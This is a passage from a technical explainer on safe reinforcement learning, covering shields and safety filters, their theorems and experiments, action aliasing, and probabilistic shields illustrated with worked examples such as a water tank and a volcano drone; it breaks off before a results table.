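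Like the mask for illegal moves, the shield applies a fixed test to plans, even though the actions it allows at level 3 depend on what the agent can do at level 9.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a redescription is a fair defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, some reject apparent counterexamples to property alpha because the property was meant only for changes of menu that tell the agent nothing new about the options. *Notes to Preferences* questions whether anyone can separate these changes from the others without relying on criteria like property alpha itself. This is less of a problem for the tank, because a designer can use the model to identify the plans that involve closing the valve at level 9 without knowing what the agent prefers.

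### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

| Setting | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on two grids (9 × 9 and 15 × 9) | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent; on the smaller grid, don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s and 0.6 s | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | Don't hit a wall | 2 s | No crashes, and faster learning |
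| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without a diver if there is enough oxygen | Not given | No violations, and about the same learning |
| Water tank | The rule above | Under 1 s | The best policy, reached much sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, the agents without a shield also reached the best policy, but took longer than those with one.

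On the grids, performance depended on how the shield replaced unsafe actions. The agent could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. This let the agent learn about several actions from a single step. On the larger grid, only the agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty for unsafe suggestions found the best path. The others settled for worse paths.

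The paper presents these results mainly as learning curves, so it is hard to tell how many accidents the shields prevented, but Waga and colleagues counted accidents for the water tank. Over 30 training runs of 500,000 steps each, an average of about 1,884 episodes per run without a shield included an empty tank, a full tank or a valve that switched too soon. The best policy from each run had none of these problems in testing, even without a shield, so the main benefit of a shield in this setting is safety during training.

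In newer experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone shares a grid with a second drone, and the shield is designed for the case where the second drone tries to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. In another test, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5%. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly all the way around a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it take a shorter path between the buildings, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward.

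### What the guarantees assume about the model

The safety guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything the real system can do. For example, if the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow opening the valve at 93 litres, and the level could rise to 93 + 3 × 3 = 102 litres. The abstraction may also include things the system never does, so a rough model can be enough.

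An abstraction that allows more behaviour than the real environment has is safe, but makes the shield stricter than necessary. If the inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would bring the level to at most 97, but the shield would still block it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimal interference only relative to the abstraction. They show that every action the shield blocks would be risky in some environment that fits the abstraction, but that environment may not be the real one.

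When the shield detects behaviour that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won for the agent and the shield allows every action from then on, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". A designer could instead have the shield switch to an emergency action, but without a correct model nobody could guarantee that this was safe either.

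The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of states marked as collisions, but can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. In the Seaquest experiment, the agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield received its inputs directly from the emulator. The shield's perfect record is therefore little evidence of how a shield would perform with imperfect sensors.

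At 5 litres, whether the agent may close the valve depends on when the agent last opened it, so Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the agent observes the shield's state as well as the tank's. The tank and the shield together then form an ordinary MDP, and algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge here.

Complicated rules can make a shield impractical to compute. Alechina and Logan note that the size of the automaton for a temporal-logic formula of length n can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. The game contains that automaton, and solving it takes time proportional to the game's size. Cano and colleagues save time by enforcing simpler limits first. For a vehicle on a 470 × 120 grid, their algorithm discards the states that already break limits on position or speed before considering higher-order limits such as acceleration. This reduced the computing time from 48.1 to 19.1 seconds.

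If no model is available, the agent can learn one during training. Waga and colleagues do this by building an automaton from the agent's experience and regularly recomputing the shield. They prove the shield is safe once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. Until then, safety isn't guaranteed, because the shield treats actions it has no data on as safe so that the agent can explore. In all seven of their test environments, this shield led to fewer unsafe training episodes than training without one, but didn't eliminate them. For the water tank, it also increased the total running time from about 31 minutes to 101.

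## A simulated car trained behind a safety filter

The states of the water tank fit in a table, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. Oh and colleagues prove that a suitable filter and a zero-tolerance constraint give the same result in this setting too. They also prove that an ordinary algorithm with no information about safety can find the best safe policy by training behind the filter.

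### The equivalence theorem

Let Ω* be the maximal safe set, and let φ(s, a) again be the action the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. Oh and colleagues call the filter perfect if it leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

The theorem compares a constrained problem with a filtered one. In the constrained problem, the agent maximizes expected discounted return at zero tolerance. The filtered problem has no constraint, but the filter is part of the environment, so the reward and the next state depend on φ(s, a) instead of a.

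According to the theorem, the car never fails during training, whatever actions the agent proposes. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. Finally, if the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, running that policy through the same filter also gives a return within ε of the best possible in the constrained problem.

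The proof makes four assumptions:

- A1: Ω* is closed and contains at least one state, and the transition probabilities and rewards are regular enough for expected returns to exist.
- A2: Every training run starts in Ω*.
- A3: The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A4: A perfect filter exists, and it doesn't change over time.

It then proceeds in four steps:

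1. Training is safe. The car starts in Ω* (A1, A2), and the filter outputs only actions that keep it there (A4).
2. The filtered problem is an ordinary MDP. Neither the car nor the filter changes over time (A3, A4), so a proposal always has the same probabilities and rewards in a given state. An algorithm's convergence proof therefore still applies.
3. The best returns are equal. In both problems, the best return V(s) solves a Bellman equation, in which V(s) is the highest available value of immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. The constrained problem takes the maximum over safe actions, and the filtered problem takes it over everything the filter can output. A perfect filter can output every safe action and nothing else (A4), so the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded (A3), the equation has only one solution.
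4. The learned policy keeps its return. Running it through the filter produces the same actions and rewards as in the filtered problem, so a policy within ε of the best there is also within ε of the best safe policy.

We can check step 3 with three actions. Suppose steering left is worth 5, steering right is worth 8, and driving straight on is unsafe. If the filter replaces "straight on" with "left", proposing left, right or straight on is worth 5, 8 or 5, respectively. If it replaces "straight on" with "right", the values are 5, 8 and 8. The best return is 8 with either replacement. But if the filter also replaced "right" with "left", every proposal would be worth 5.

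The best returns are equal from every state in Ω*, not just from the start, so the best plan is time consistent, meaning it remains best at every later state.

The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes. It also assumes that the algorithm's own conditions for convergence, such as trying every action often enough, still hold with the filter in place.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of safe reinforcement learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for approaching a target and a bonus for reaching it, but it must not hit any of four pillars or cross the square wall around the area. In the Circle task, the car earns more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to the line, and it must not cross the wall.

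The agent receives 72 sensor readings at each step in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task. The standard exact method for computing a maximal safe set becomes impractical above six continuous dimensions. Oh and colleagues instead trained a fallback policy to avoid failure as well as it could, along with a network that estimates how safe a state is. They used these to build two filters:

- The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate and switches to the fallback when the estimate is too low.
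- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It allows the proposal only if the simulated car safely comes to a stop, because a stationary car stays safe.

With both filters, the agent learned using soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run, so the agent lost all later reward. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which solves a constrained MDP by changing the policy in small steps that aim to raise the return while keeping expected cost within a limit.

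Each method had five training runs with different random seeds. The main comparison covers 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle:

| Method | Violations on Goal | Return on Goal | Violations on Circle | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | 0 | Similar to SAC alone | 0 | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Fewer than both baselines | Similar to SAC alone | Fewer than both baselines | Similar to SAC alone |
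| SAC alone | Second most | Similar to the filtered agents | Most | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most | Much lower, but similar after longer training | Second most | Very low, and similar to SAC alone after longer training |

A filter can't raise the best achievable return, because an agent without one can follow the same safe policies. The higher return on Circle must therefore come from easier learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent trying to go fast often hits the wall, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts. On Goal, the direct path is often clear, so the filter has less to prevent.

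The comparison favours the filters in some ways. The fallback policy took two million steps to train, 20 times the number allotted to Goal, and the violation counts don't include that stage. Oh and colleagues chose the value-based filter's threshold after trying several. CPO's networks had 64 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 256 for SAC.

Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The value-based filter lets some violations through, and the rollout-based filter may block a safe action if the fallback can't stop the car but a better driver could. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the returns in the table, but those returns show that an approximate filter can be permissive enough for these two tasks.

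### Filters that are stricter than necessary

Suppose a car earns 10 for reaching its goal, with γ = 0.9. The short route passes between two pillars with 20 cm to spare on each side and arrives on the fifth move, so it is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. A detour arrives on the twelfth move and is worth 10 × 0.9¹¹ = 3.14. Both routes are safe, but some filters demand more clearance than others:

| Clearance required | Short route | Best return behind the filter |
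|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | Allowed | 6.56 |
| 10 cm | Allowed | 6.56 |
| 30 cm | Blocked | 3.14 |

With the strictest filter, the algorithm still converges, but to the detour, and more training won't help. Step 3 of the proof fails because the filter no longer outputs every safe action. Blocking safe actions only worsens the result if the filter would override the best policy. The 10 cm filter also blocks some safe actions, but none that the best policy uses.

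*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) gives an upper limit on this loss for its algorithm, SAILR. SAILR has a backup policy, such as braking. Its filter compares two probabilities of failure, one if the agent takes the proposed action and then switches to the backup, and the other if the backup takes over at once. The filter intervenes if the first minus the second, called the advantage, is greater than a threshold η.

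Suppose braking at once carries a risk of 0.30 and the proposed action followed by braking carries a risk of 0.31. With η = 0.02, the filter allows the action because it adds only 0.01 to the risk. An absolute threshold of 0.05 would rule out both options. The advantage rule is relative, so it lets the agent keep exploring where the backup does little to reduce risk.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most 2P/(1 − γ), plus any error from imperfect training. Here P is the probability that the best policy would trigger the filter, with later steps discounted. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If P is 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2, before training error. If P is 0.5, the bound is 100, which is the highest possible return and so gives no information. The bound is therefore useful only when the best policy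 would rarely trigger the filter.

### Adding or removing the filter after training

Suppose an agent has learned without a filter to drive between the pillars, and an engineer then adds the 30 cm filter. When the car reaches the gap, the agent proposes driving forward and the filter makes the car reverse. The agent then drives forward again, so the car goes back and forth forever and earns nothing, although the detour is still worth 3.14. If the agent had trained behind the filter, it would have learned that proposing "forward" at the gap makes the car reverse, and it would have taken the detour.

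Control engineers call this behaviour chattering. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the same filter in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in both phases for competing robots, so that each robot's policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

Adding a filter after training can still work if it barely changes the policy's behaviour. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) adds filters to robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. The paper's own filter slows the robot when a person is near but keeps it on its planned path. In simulation, it had a 51% higher task success rate than a filter based on a control barrier function, a common method that corrects a robot's actions as it approaches the edge of a safe set. Such corrections can push the robot off its path and into situations its training data didn't cover. In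 tests on real robots, the policies succeeded about 80% of the time with or without the path-keeping filter.

Removing a filter after training causes a different problem. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig warn in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that the agent may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it. The agent has no reason to avoid an unsafe proposal if the filter replaces it with a good action.

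SAILR trains the agent to avoid triggering its safety filter. When the filter intervenes, the backup policy takes over, and the learning algorithm records a reward of −1 and the end of the run. If the agent always has at least one allowed action, the best policy in this modified problem never triggers the filter. Wagener and colleagues prove that a well-trained policy running without the filter is then almost as safe as the backup policy. With exact risk estimates, its discounted probability of failure exceeds the backup's by at most η/(1 − γ) plus the training error, where η is the filter's tolerance at each step and γ is the discount factor. For η = 0.0005 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 0.05, so even a small tolerance can add up.

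In one test, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. A simple filter based only on predicted height prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe after Wagener and colleagues removed the filter. They think the filter probably left no allowed action in some states. Policies trained with filters that planned several steps ahead stayed safe after the filters were removed.

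### Action aliasing

Even if the filter stays in place, it can hide information that the agent needs to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe proposals then lead to the same executed action, an effect the paper calls action aliasing.

Suppose a car's steering command u can range from −1 to 1, but only commands up to 0.4 are safe. If executing u has a value of 10 − 50(u − 0.2)², the best command is 0.2, with a value of 10. The filter replaces any proposal above 0.4 with 0.4, so all such proposals have a value of 10 − 50(0.4 − 0.2)² = 8. An agent that proposes 0.7 gets the same value when it tries 0.6 or 0.8. If it learns only from the slope of the value at its current proposal, it keeps proposing 0.7.

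A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as a final layer of the policy. The learning signal disappears in both cases, but at different points in the calculation:

| At a proposal of 0.7 | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action the critic evaluates | 0.7 (proposed) | 0.4 (executed) |
| Slope of the true value there | 0 | −100 × (0.4 − 0.2) = −20 |
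| Change in executed action per unit of proposal | Not used | 0 |
| Learning signal | 0 | −20 × 0 = 0 |

When the filter is part of the environment, the signal is zero only if the critic is accurate, and a critic with small errors may still slope in a useful direction. When the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm multiplies the signal by zero however accurate the critic is. With several controls, the filter removes only the part of the signal that points straight out of the safe region, so the agent can still improve by moving along the region's edge.

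Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both treatments. For a common type of algorithm that samples actions from a probability distribution and estimates the values of states instead of actions, the updates are also identical. The treatments differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. The team tested TD3 on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a heating system. Without a remedy for aliasing, the treatments did about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

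The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the agent loses one point per unit of correction, it loses 0.3 points for proposing 0.7 but only 0.1 for proposing 0.5, so it moves towards the safe region. Once its proposal is below 0.4, the ordinary slope leads it to 0.2. With remedies of this kind, TD3 with the filter in the policy matched or beat TD3 with the filter and a penalty in the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

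The penalty doesn't change the best return in principle, because the best policy can avoid it by proposing only safe actions. But an agent that explores with random noise may incur it whenever it operates near the edge of the safe region. This may be why the remedies slightly worsened results for the random-action algorithm on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. On the pendulum, a large penalty could also make TD3 perform much worse.

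The safety filters in Oh and colleagues' experiment also merge many proposals, since every unsafe proposal in a given state triggers the same fallback policy, but their agents still learned well. SAC samples actions from its policy at random during training, so an agent that tends to propose unsafe actions will often still try safe ones and learn their value. Aliasing therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it can prevent an algorithm from reaching the good policy the theorem starts from.

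The algorithm can learn from either the proposed action or the executed one, and the right choice depends on whether the filter will stay after training. If it will, crediting the result to the proposed action is correct, because the proposal will have the same effect later. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) aims to remove the filter, so it trains the policy on the executed safe actions. Training on the proposed actions would make the critic overvalue unsafe ones, because the filter had prevented their consequences.

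Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG* that if a filter is still learning and wrongly lets unsafe but rewarding actions through early on, the agent may get stuck proposing them. Their method assigns rejected actions a value of zero. Since rewards in their setting are never negative, a rejected action can't look better than a safe one.

### When the safe set is learned

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that doesn't require the designer to know how the system moves. It starts with a simple backup controller and a small set of states in which that controller is known to keep the system safe forever. Outside this set, the shield uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state and how uncertain that prediction is.

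When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts where the system could go if it took that action and then followed the backup for a fixed number of steps. It allows the action only if the likely states avoid all forbidden regions and end up inside the small safe set. Otherwise, the backup acts. As the model improves, the predictions become more precise and the shield can allow more actions.

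This guarantee is weaker than the one for a perfect filter. Each step is allowed a small probability of failure, and the total probability of failure is at most the sum of these allowances. For example, allowing 0.0001 per step limits the probability of failure over 1,000 steps to 0.1. The bound holds whatever the agent proposes, but only if the backup and its safe set are correct and the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Some violations occurred early in training, when the estimates were still poor.

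The shield can also block an action at first and later allow it in the same state with the same alternatives. This doesn't violate contraction consistency, because the later decision uses new information about the action's risk.

By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of the ten test environments. In seven of them, it had the highest or joint highest average return among the methods with no violations. But the shield doesn't guarantee the best safe return, because its safe set may be much smaller than the maximal one. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot earns one point per step for staying upright and more for moving forward, the shield replaced every action the agent chose with one from the backup controller. The robot stayed safe and earned exactly 1,000 points in 1,000 steps.

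## Two risky actions that are acceptable only one at a time

If a designer accepts some risk of failure, that risk has to be divided among the branches a run could take. Heck and colleagues show the consequences with a very small MDP. A run moves to one of two states, each with probability 0.5. Each state offers one safe action and one that is certain to end in failure. The total probability of failure may be at most 0.5.

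Suppose a cheap drone measures gases at a volcano. The wind carries it to the north vent on half of its flights and to the south vent on the other half. At either vent, the drone can hover at a safe height, which earns nothing, or dive. A dive destroys the drone, but the readings it sends on the way down are worth 10 at the north vent and 8 at the south vent. The operator is willing to lose the drone on at most half of all flights.

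| Policy | Expected return | Probability of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hover at both vents | 0 | 0 |
| Dive only at the north vent | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 |
| Dive only at the south vent | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 |
| Dive at both vents | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 |

The best policy within the limit dives only at the north vent, and randomising doesn't improve on it. If the drone dives with probability a at the north vent and b at the south vent, it earns 5a + 4b on average and fails with probability (a + b)/2. The limit therefore requires a + b to be at most 1. A dive adds the same risk at either vent but earns more at the north one, so the best choice is a = 1 and b = 0.

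### Rules that check one action at a time

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk from the current state onwards, using the same kind of threshold as the delivery drone's probabilistic shield. If no action meets the threshold, the paper's shield allows those nearly as safe as the safest one.

With a limit of 0.5, this rule blocks both dives at the volcano, because a dive carries a risk of 1 once the drone is at a vent. The drone therefore always hovers and earns nothing. The rule is too strict here because it does not account for the drone reaching each vent on only half of its flights.

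A designer could correct for this by multiplying an action's risk by the probability of reaching the state. Each dive then contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit. But a shield that checks each contribution separately allows both dives. An agent that maximises reward will make both, earning 9 and losing the drone on every flight.

Both vents carry the same risk, so a rule based only on risk gives no reason to prefer one. A mask that allows diving only at the north vent produces the best policy, but to choose it the designer has to know which readings are worth more. If the north readings were worth 7, diving there would earn only 3.5 on average, and the mask should allow the south dive instead.

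A threshold on current risk can also be too lax, as another MDP from Heck and colleagues shows. Suppose a flight has three legs. On each of the first two, the drone can take a shortcut with a 0.1 risk of crashing or a detour with no risk. The last leg has a risk of 0.1 whatever the drone does. With a limit of 0.2, the rule allows the first shortcut, because taking it, then the detour, then the last leg gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. On the second leg, the calculation ignores the risk already taken and gives 0.19 again, so the rule allows that shortcut too. A drone that takes both shortcuts has a total crash risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the limit.

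Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same compromise for a shield computed from recorded data. They note that their shield, unlike some others, does not enforce the limit from the initial state.

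### A choice that changes although its menu does not

Now suppose the operator can no longer use the north vent for dives. The best policy is then to dive at the south vent, which earns 4 with a total risk of 0.5. The drone used to hover there, and its best action has changed even though it has the same two actions at that vent, with the same rewards and risks, and can't fly from one vent to the other.

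This can't happen in an MDP without a constraint, where an action's value depends only on what can follow it. It also differs from the water tank example, where the valve jam at level 9 changed the choice at level 3 because the water could rise from level 3 to level 9. At the volcano, the change is on a branch that the drone can't reach from the south vent. Losing an action also made the tank's shield stricter, whereas closing the north vent frees up risk for a dive that the drone previously had to avoid.

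No fixed preference between "hover" and "dive" at the south vent explains both choices, but the choices are consistent if the options are plans for the whole flight. Before the closure, the drone has four plans, and the best of the three within the limit is to dive only at the north vent. The closure removes that plan, so contraction consistency allows the change, as it did for the tank. If the south vent closed instead, the chosen plan would remain available and the drone would still dive at the north vent. The test is also fixed, because a plan's total risk doesn't depend on which other plans exist.

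Under this defence, the drone hovers at the south vent because it would have dived at the north vent if the wind had been different, which is an odd reason to hover. The plan also isn't time consistent, because a fresh limit of 0.5 at the north vent would forbid the dive. The delivery drone's plan to fly east and then north isn't time consistent either.

### Safe policies that combine into an unsafe one

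The same difficulty came up in earlier work on permissive schedulers. A scheduler is a policy, and a permissive scheduler gives each state a set of permitted actions instead of a single action. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two choices, first between a and b and later between c and d. The limit on the risk of failure is 0.3, and only the combination of a and c exceeds it, with a risk of 0.36.

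These results would follow, for instance, if a led to the second choice with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, and c then led to failure with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4:

| | Then c | Then d |
|---|---|---|
| First a | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| First b | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

Three of the four policies are safe, and together they use all four actions. A designer who permits every action that some safe policy uses therefore also permits the unsafe policy, a followed by c.

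Memory solves this problem for policies that don't randomise, because both choices lie on the same path. A shield that records the first action can allow c after b and block it after a. Memory doesn't help at the volcano, because the drone visits only one vent per flight and its history contains nothing about the other.

The number of action combinations that a shield must exclude can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues prove this for minimal conflict sets, which are sets of actions that together break the limit when no smaller subset does.

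In the proof, the agent passes through n states in a row and fails if it reaches the end. In each state, action a continues with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the run safely, while action b always continues. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.5^(n/2 + 1), which is 0.125 for n = 4. A policy that uses b once then fails with probability 0.125, which is just acceptable, but one that uses it twice fails with probability 0.25. Any two of the four b actions therefore form a minimal conflict set, so there are six such sets. With n = 20, any ten of the 20 b actions form a minimal conflict set, so there are 184,756.

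Junges and colleagues avoid the list by working with one safe permissive scheduler at a time. A constraint solver finds a scheduler whose riskiest policy is within the limit, and the agent learns which of the policies permitted by that scheduler has the lowest expected cost. The solver then excludes that policy and looks for another scheduler. The benefit of trying more schedulers depends on the task. In a test where a robot had to avoid a janitor, the first scheduler permitted the best safe policy. In another, a robot explored a grid while staying in contact with its controller. The lowest expected cost was 113.3 after one scheduler, 74.9 after two and 57.3 after three, compared with 54.5 for the best safe policy.

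The solver needs a way to choose among safe schedulers. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) assigns a penalty to each blocked action and minimises the total. If blocking the north dive carries the higher penalty, the resulting mask allows the north dive and blocks the south one. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. It also proves that a scheduler can achieve more by drawing the set of permitted actions at random. At the volcano, for example, the scheduler could permit diving on half of the visits to each vent.

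Wu, Zhang and Lin (2017), in *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning*, work in the opposite direction. They start by permitting everything, then repeatedly search for a policy that breaks the limit and remove its most probable path to failure. They note that each path may respect the limit even though together they break it. The two dives are an example, since each accounts for a probability of only 0.5. Removing either one solves the problem, but because both are equally probable, the method could remove the more valuable one.

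### Why no shield can have both guarantees

At zero tolerance, a shield can have both strong safety (it makes every policy safe) and strong permissiveness (it leaves every safe policy unchanged). Heck and colleagues use the volcano's MDP to prove that this isn't always possible once some risk is acceptable. Suppose a shield did have both properties at the volcano:

1. The policy "dive only at the north vent" fails with probability 0.5, so it is safe. The shield must leave it unchanged and therefore allows the north dive.
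2. The policy "dive only at the south vent" is safe for the same reason, so the shield also allows the south dive.
3. Now the agent follows "dive at both vents", which copies the first policy at the north vent and the second at the south vent. The shield can't distinguish the copy from the originals, so it allows both dives.
4. The shield has left "dive at both vents" unchanged. This policy always fails, so the shield doesn't have strong safety after all.

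The proof works for any other limit ν strictly between 0 and 1 if the drone reaches the vents less often. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The drone reaches each vent with probability x, crashes on the way with probability ν − x and otherwise returns safely. Diving at one vent brings the total risk to exactly ν, and diving at both brings it to ν + x. With a limit of 0.1, x is 0.05, so the total risk is 0.1 with one dive and 0.15 with two.

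A policy-level constraint can permit both single-dive policies and reject the policy that makes both dives, which no shield can do. A shield doesn't have to reduce the reward, though, since the mask that allows only the north dive is safe and leaves the best policy unchanged. But a designer who has to build the shield before anyone knows the rewards may block the wrong dive.

The theorem applies to shields whose only inputs are the history and the current proposal. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove counterparts of both guarantees for a shield that also requires the agent to declare how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states.

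### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that each preserve one of the strong guarantees and weaken the other. Both keep a running total for the path the agent has followed, but they differ in their assumptions about the other branches.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the safest actions on every other branch. It adds up how much each choice has raised the lowest achievable risk, which Heck and colleagues call the incurred risk:

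incurred risk = Σₖ P(hₖ) × (lowest risk after choice k − lowest risk before it)

Here P(hₖ) is the probability of the history up to that choice. The shield allows a choice if the total is at most the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield assumes the agent takes the riskiest actions on every other branch. It adds up how much each choice has lowered the highest possible risk, again weighted by P(hₖ). It allows risky choices only once this total is at least the initial highest possible risk minus the limit.

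On the flight with three legs, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 and the highest is 0.271, so a limit of 0.2 works out as follows:

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Incurred risk at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | Highest risk lowered by at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Shortcut on the first leg | Allowed: 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 | Blocked: 0.271 − 0.271 = 0 |
| Shortcut on the second leg | Blocked after a first shortcut: 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.171 | Allowed after a detour: 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081 |

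With either shield, a drone that always tries to take the shortcut takes exactly one, and its total risk is 0.19. The threshold on current risk allowed both shortcuts because it kept no running total of risk.

But the optimistic shield can fail even here if the agent randomises. Suppose the drone tosses a coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour on the first leg, and always takes the shortcut on the second. Its incurred risk is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 after the first choice, then rises to 0.0855 if it took the first shortcut and to 0.09 if it took the detour. Both totals are below the limit of 0.1, so the shield allows every choice, but the overall risk is (0.271 + 0.19)/2 = 0.2305. This happens because the coin toss creates two branches, and the shield calculates the risk on each as if the drone will act safely on the other.

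In the volcano example, the optimistic shield allows both dives, as does the rule that checks each contribution on its own, and the pessimistic shield blocks both. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield always has strong permissiveness and the pessimistic shield always has strong safety. Each shield also has a weaker guarantee that applies to a single path. The choices the optimistic shield allows on any one path are always compatible with some safe policy, and the pessimistic shield blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far.

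### Saturated shields

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these extremes. A saturated shield makes every policy safe and couldn't leave any more policies unchanged without losing that guarantee. The volcano example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any p from 0 to 1, one of them allows the north dive with probability up to p and the south dive with probability up to 1 − p. An agent that learns behind that shield can earn 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p.

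| Shield | Dives allowed | Highest possible risk | Best return behind the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated, p = 0 | South | 0.5 | 4 |
| Saturated, p = 0.5 | Each with probability up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Saturated, p = 1 | North | 0.5 | 5 |
| Optimistic | Both | 1 | 9 |

If p is 0.5, the agent has to learn to randomise, because if it chooses to dive with probability 1, the shield makes it hover instead and it receives no reward.

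Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield allows exactly the choices that at least one saturated shield allows. Every saturated shield also allows whatever the pessimistic shield allows. They also prove that a saturated shield exists whenever some policy is safe, but the proof doesn't provide a general way to compute one.

### Building a shield from recorded choices

To approximate a saturated shield, Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices, each with the history that led to it, and add each choice to the shield unless the riskiest policy the enlarged shield would allow exceeds the limit. The shield stays safe at every stage and becomes more permissive as the log grows.

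The shield will allow whichever dive comes first in the log, north or south, and block the other, because allowing both would permit a policy that always fails. If the south dive comes first, the drone will earn 4 instead of 5.

An online version adds permitted choices while the agent is operating. It updates the shield only after each episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. Updating the shield at every step would avoid this delay, but Heck and colleagues show that the agent's overall behaviour might then be unsafe, even if each shield in the sequence is safe.

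Suppose that before the first flight, the shield allows only hovering. If the wind carries the drone to the north vent and the agent proposes a dive, the update allows it because adding the north dive is safe while the south dive is still blocked. The same happens at the south vent, since the north dive is still blocked. The drone therefore dives at whichever vent it reaches and is certain to be lost on this flight. To prevent this, the shield has to be fixed before the wind carries the drone to either vent.

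### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four tasks. One is a corridor, a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. In two others, a drone makes deliveries on a grid with obstacles and a zone where it can hit other drones. The grid is 13 × 8 in one of these tasks and 21 × 15 in the other. In the power management task, the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out.

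The table shows results for a greedy agent, which pursues reward and ignores safety, under a failure limit of 20%. Each cell gives the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, then the probability of failure. The classical shield allows only the safest actions. The relative-threshold shield, included as a baseline, is a variant of the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018).

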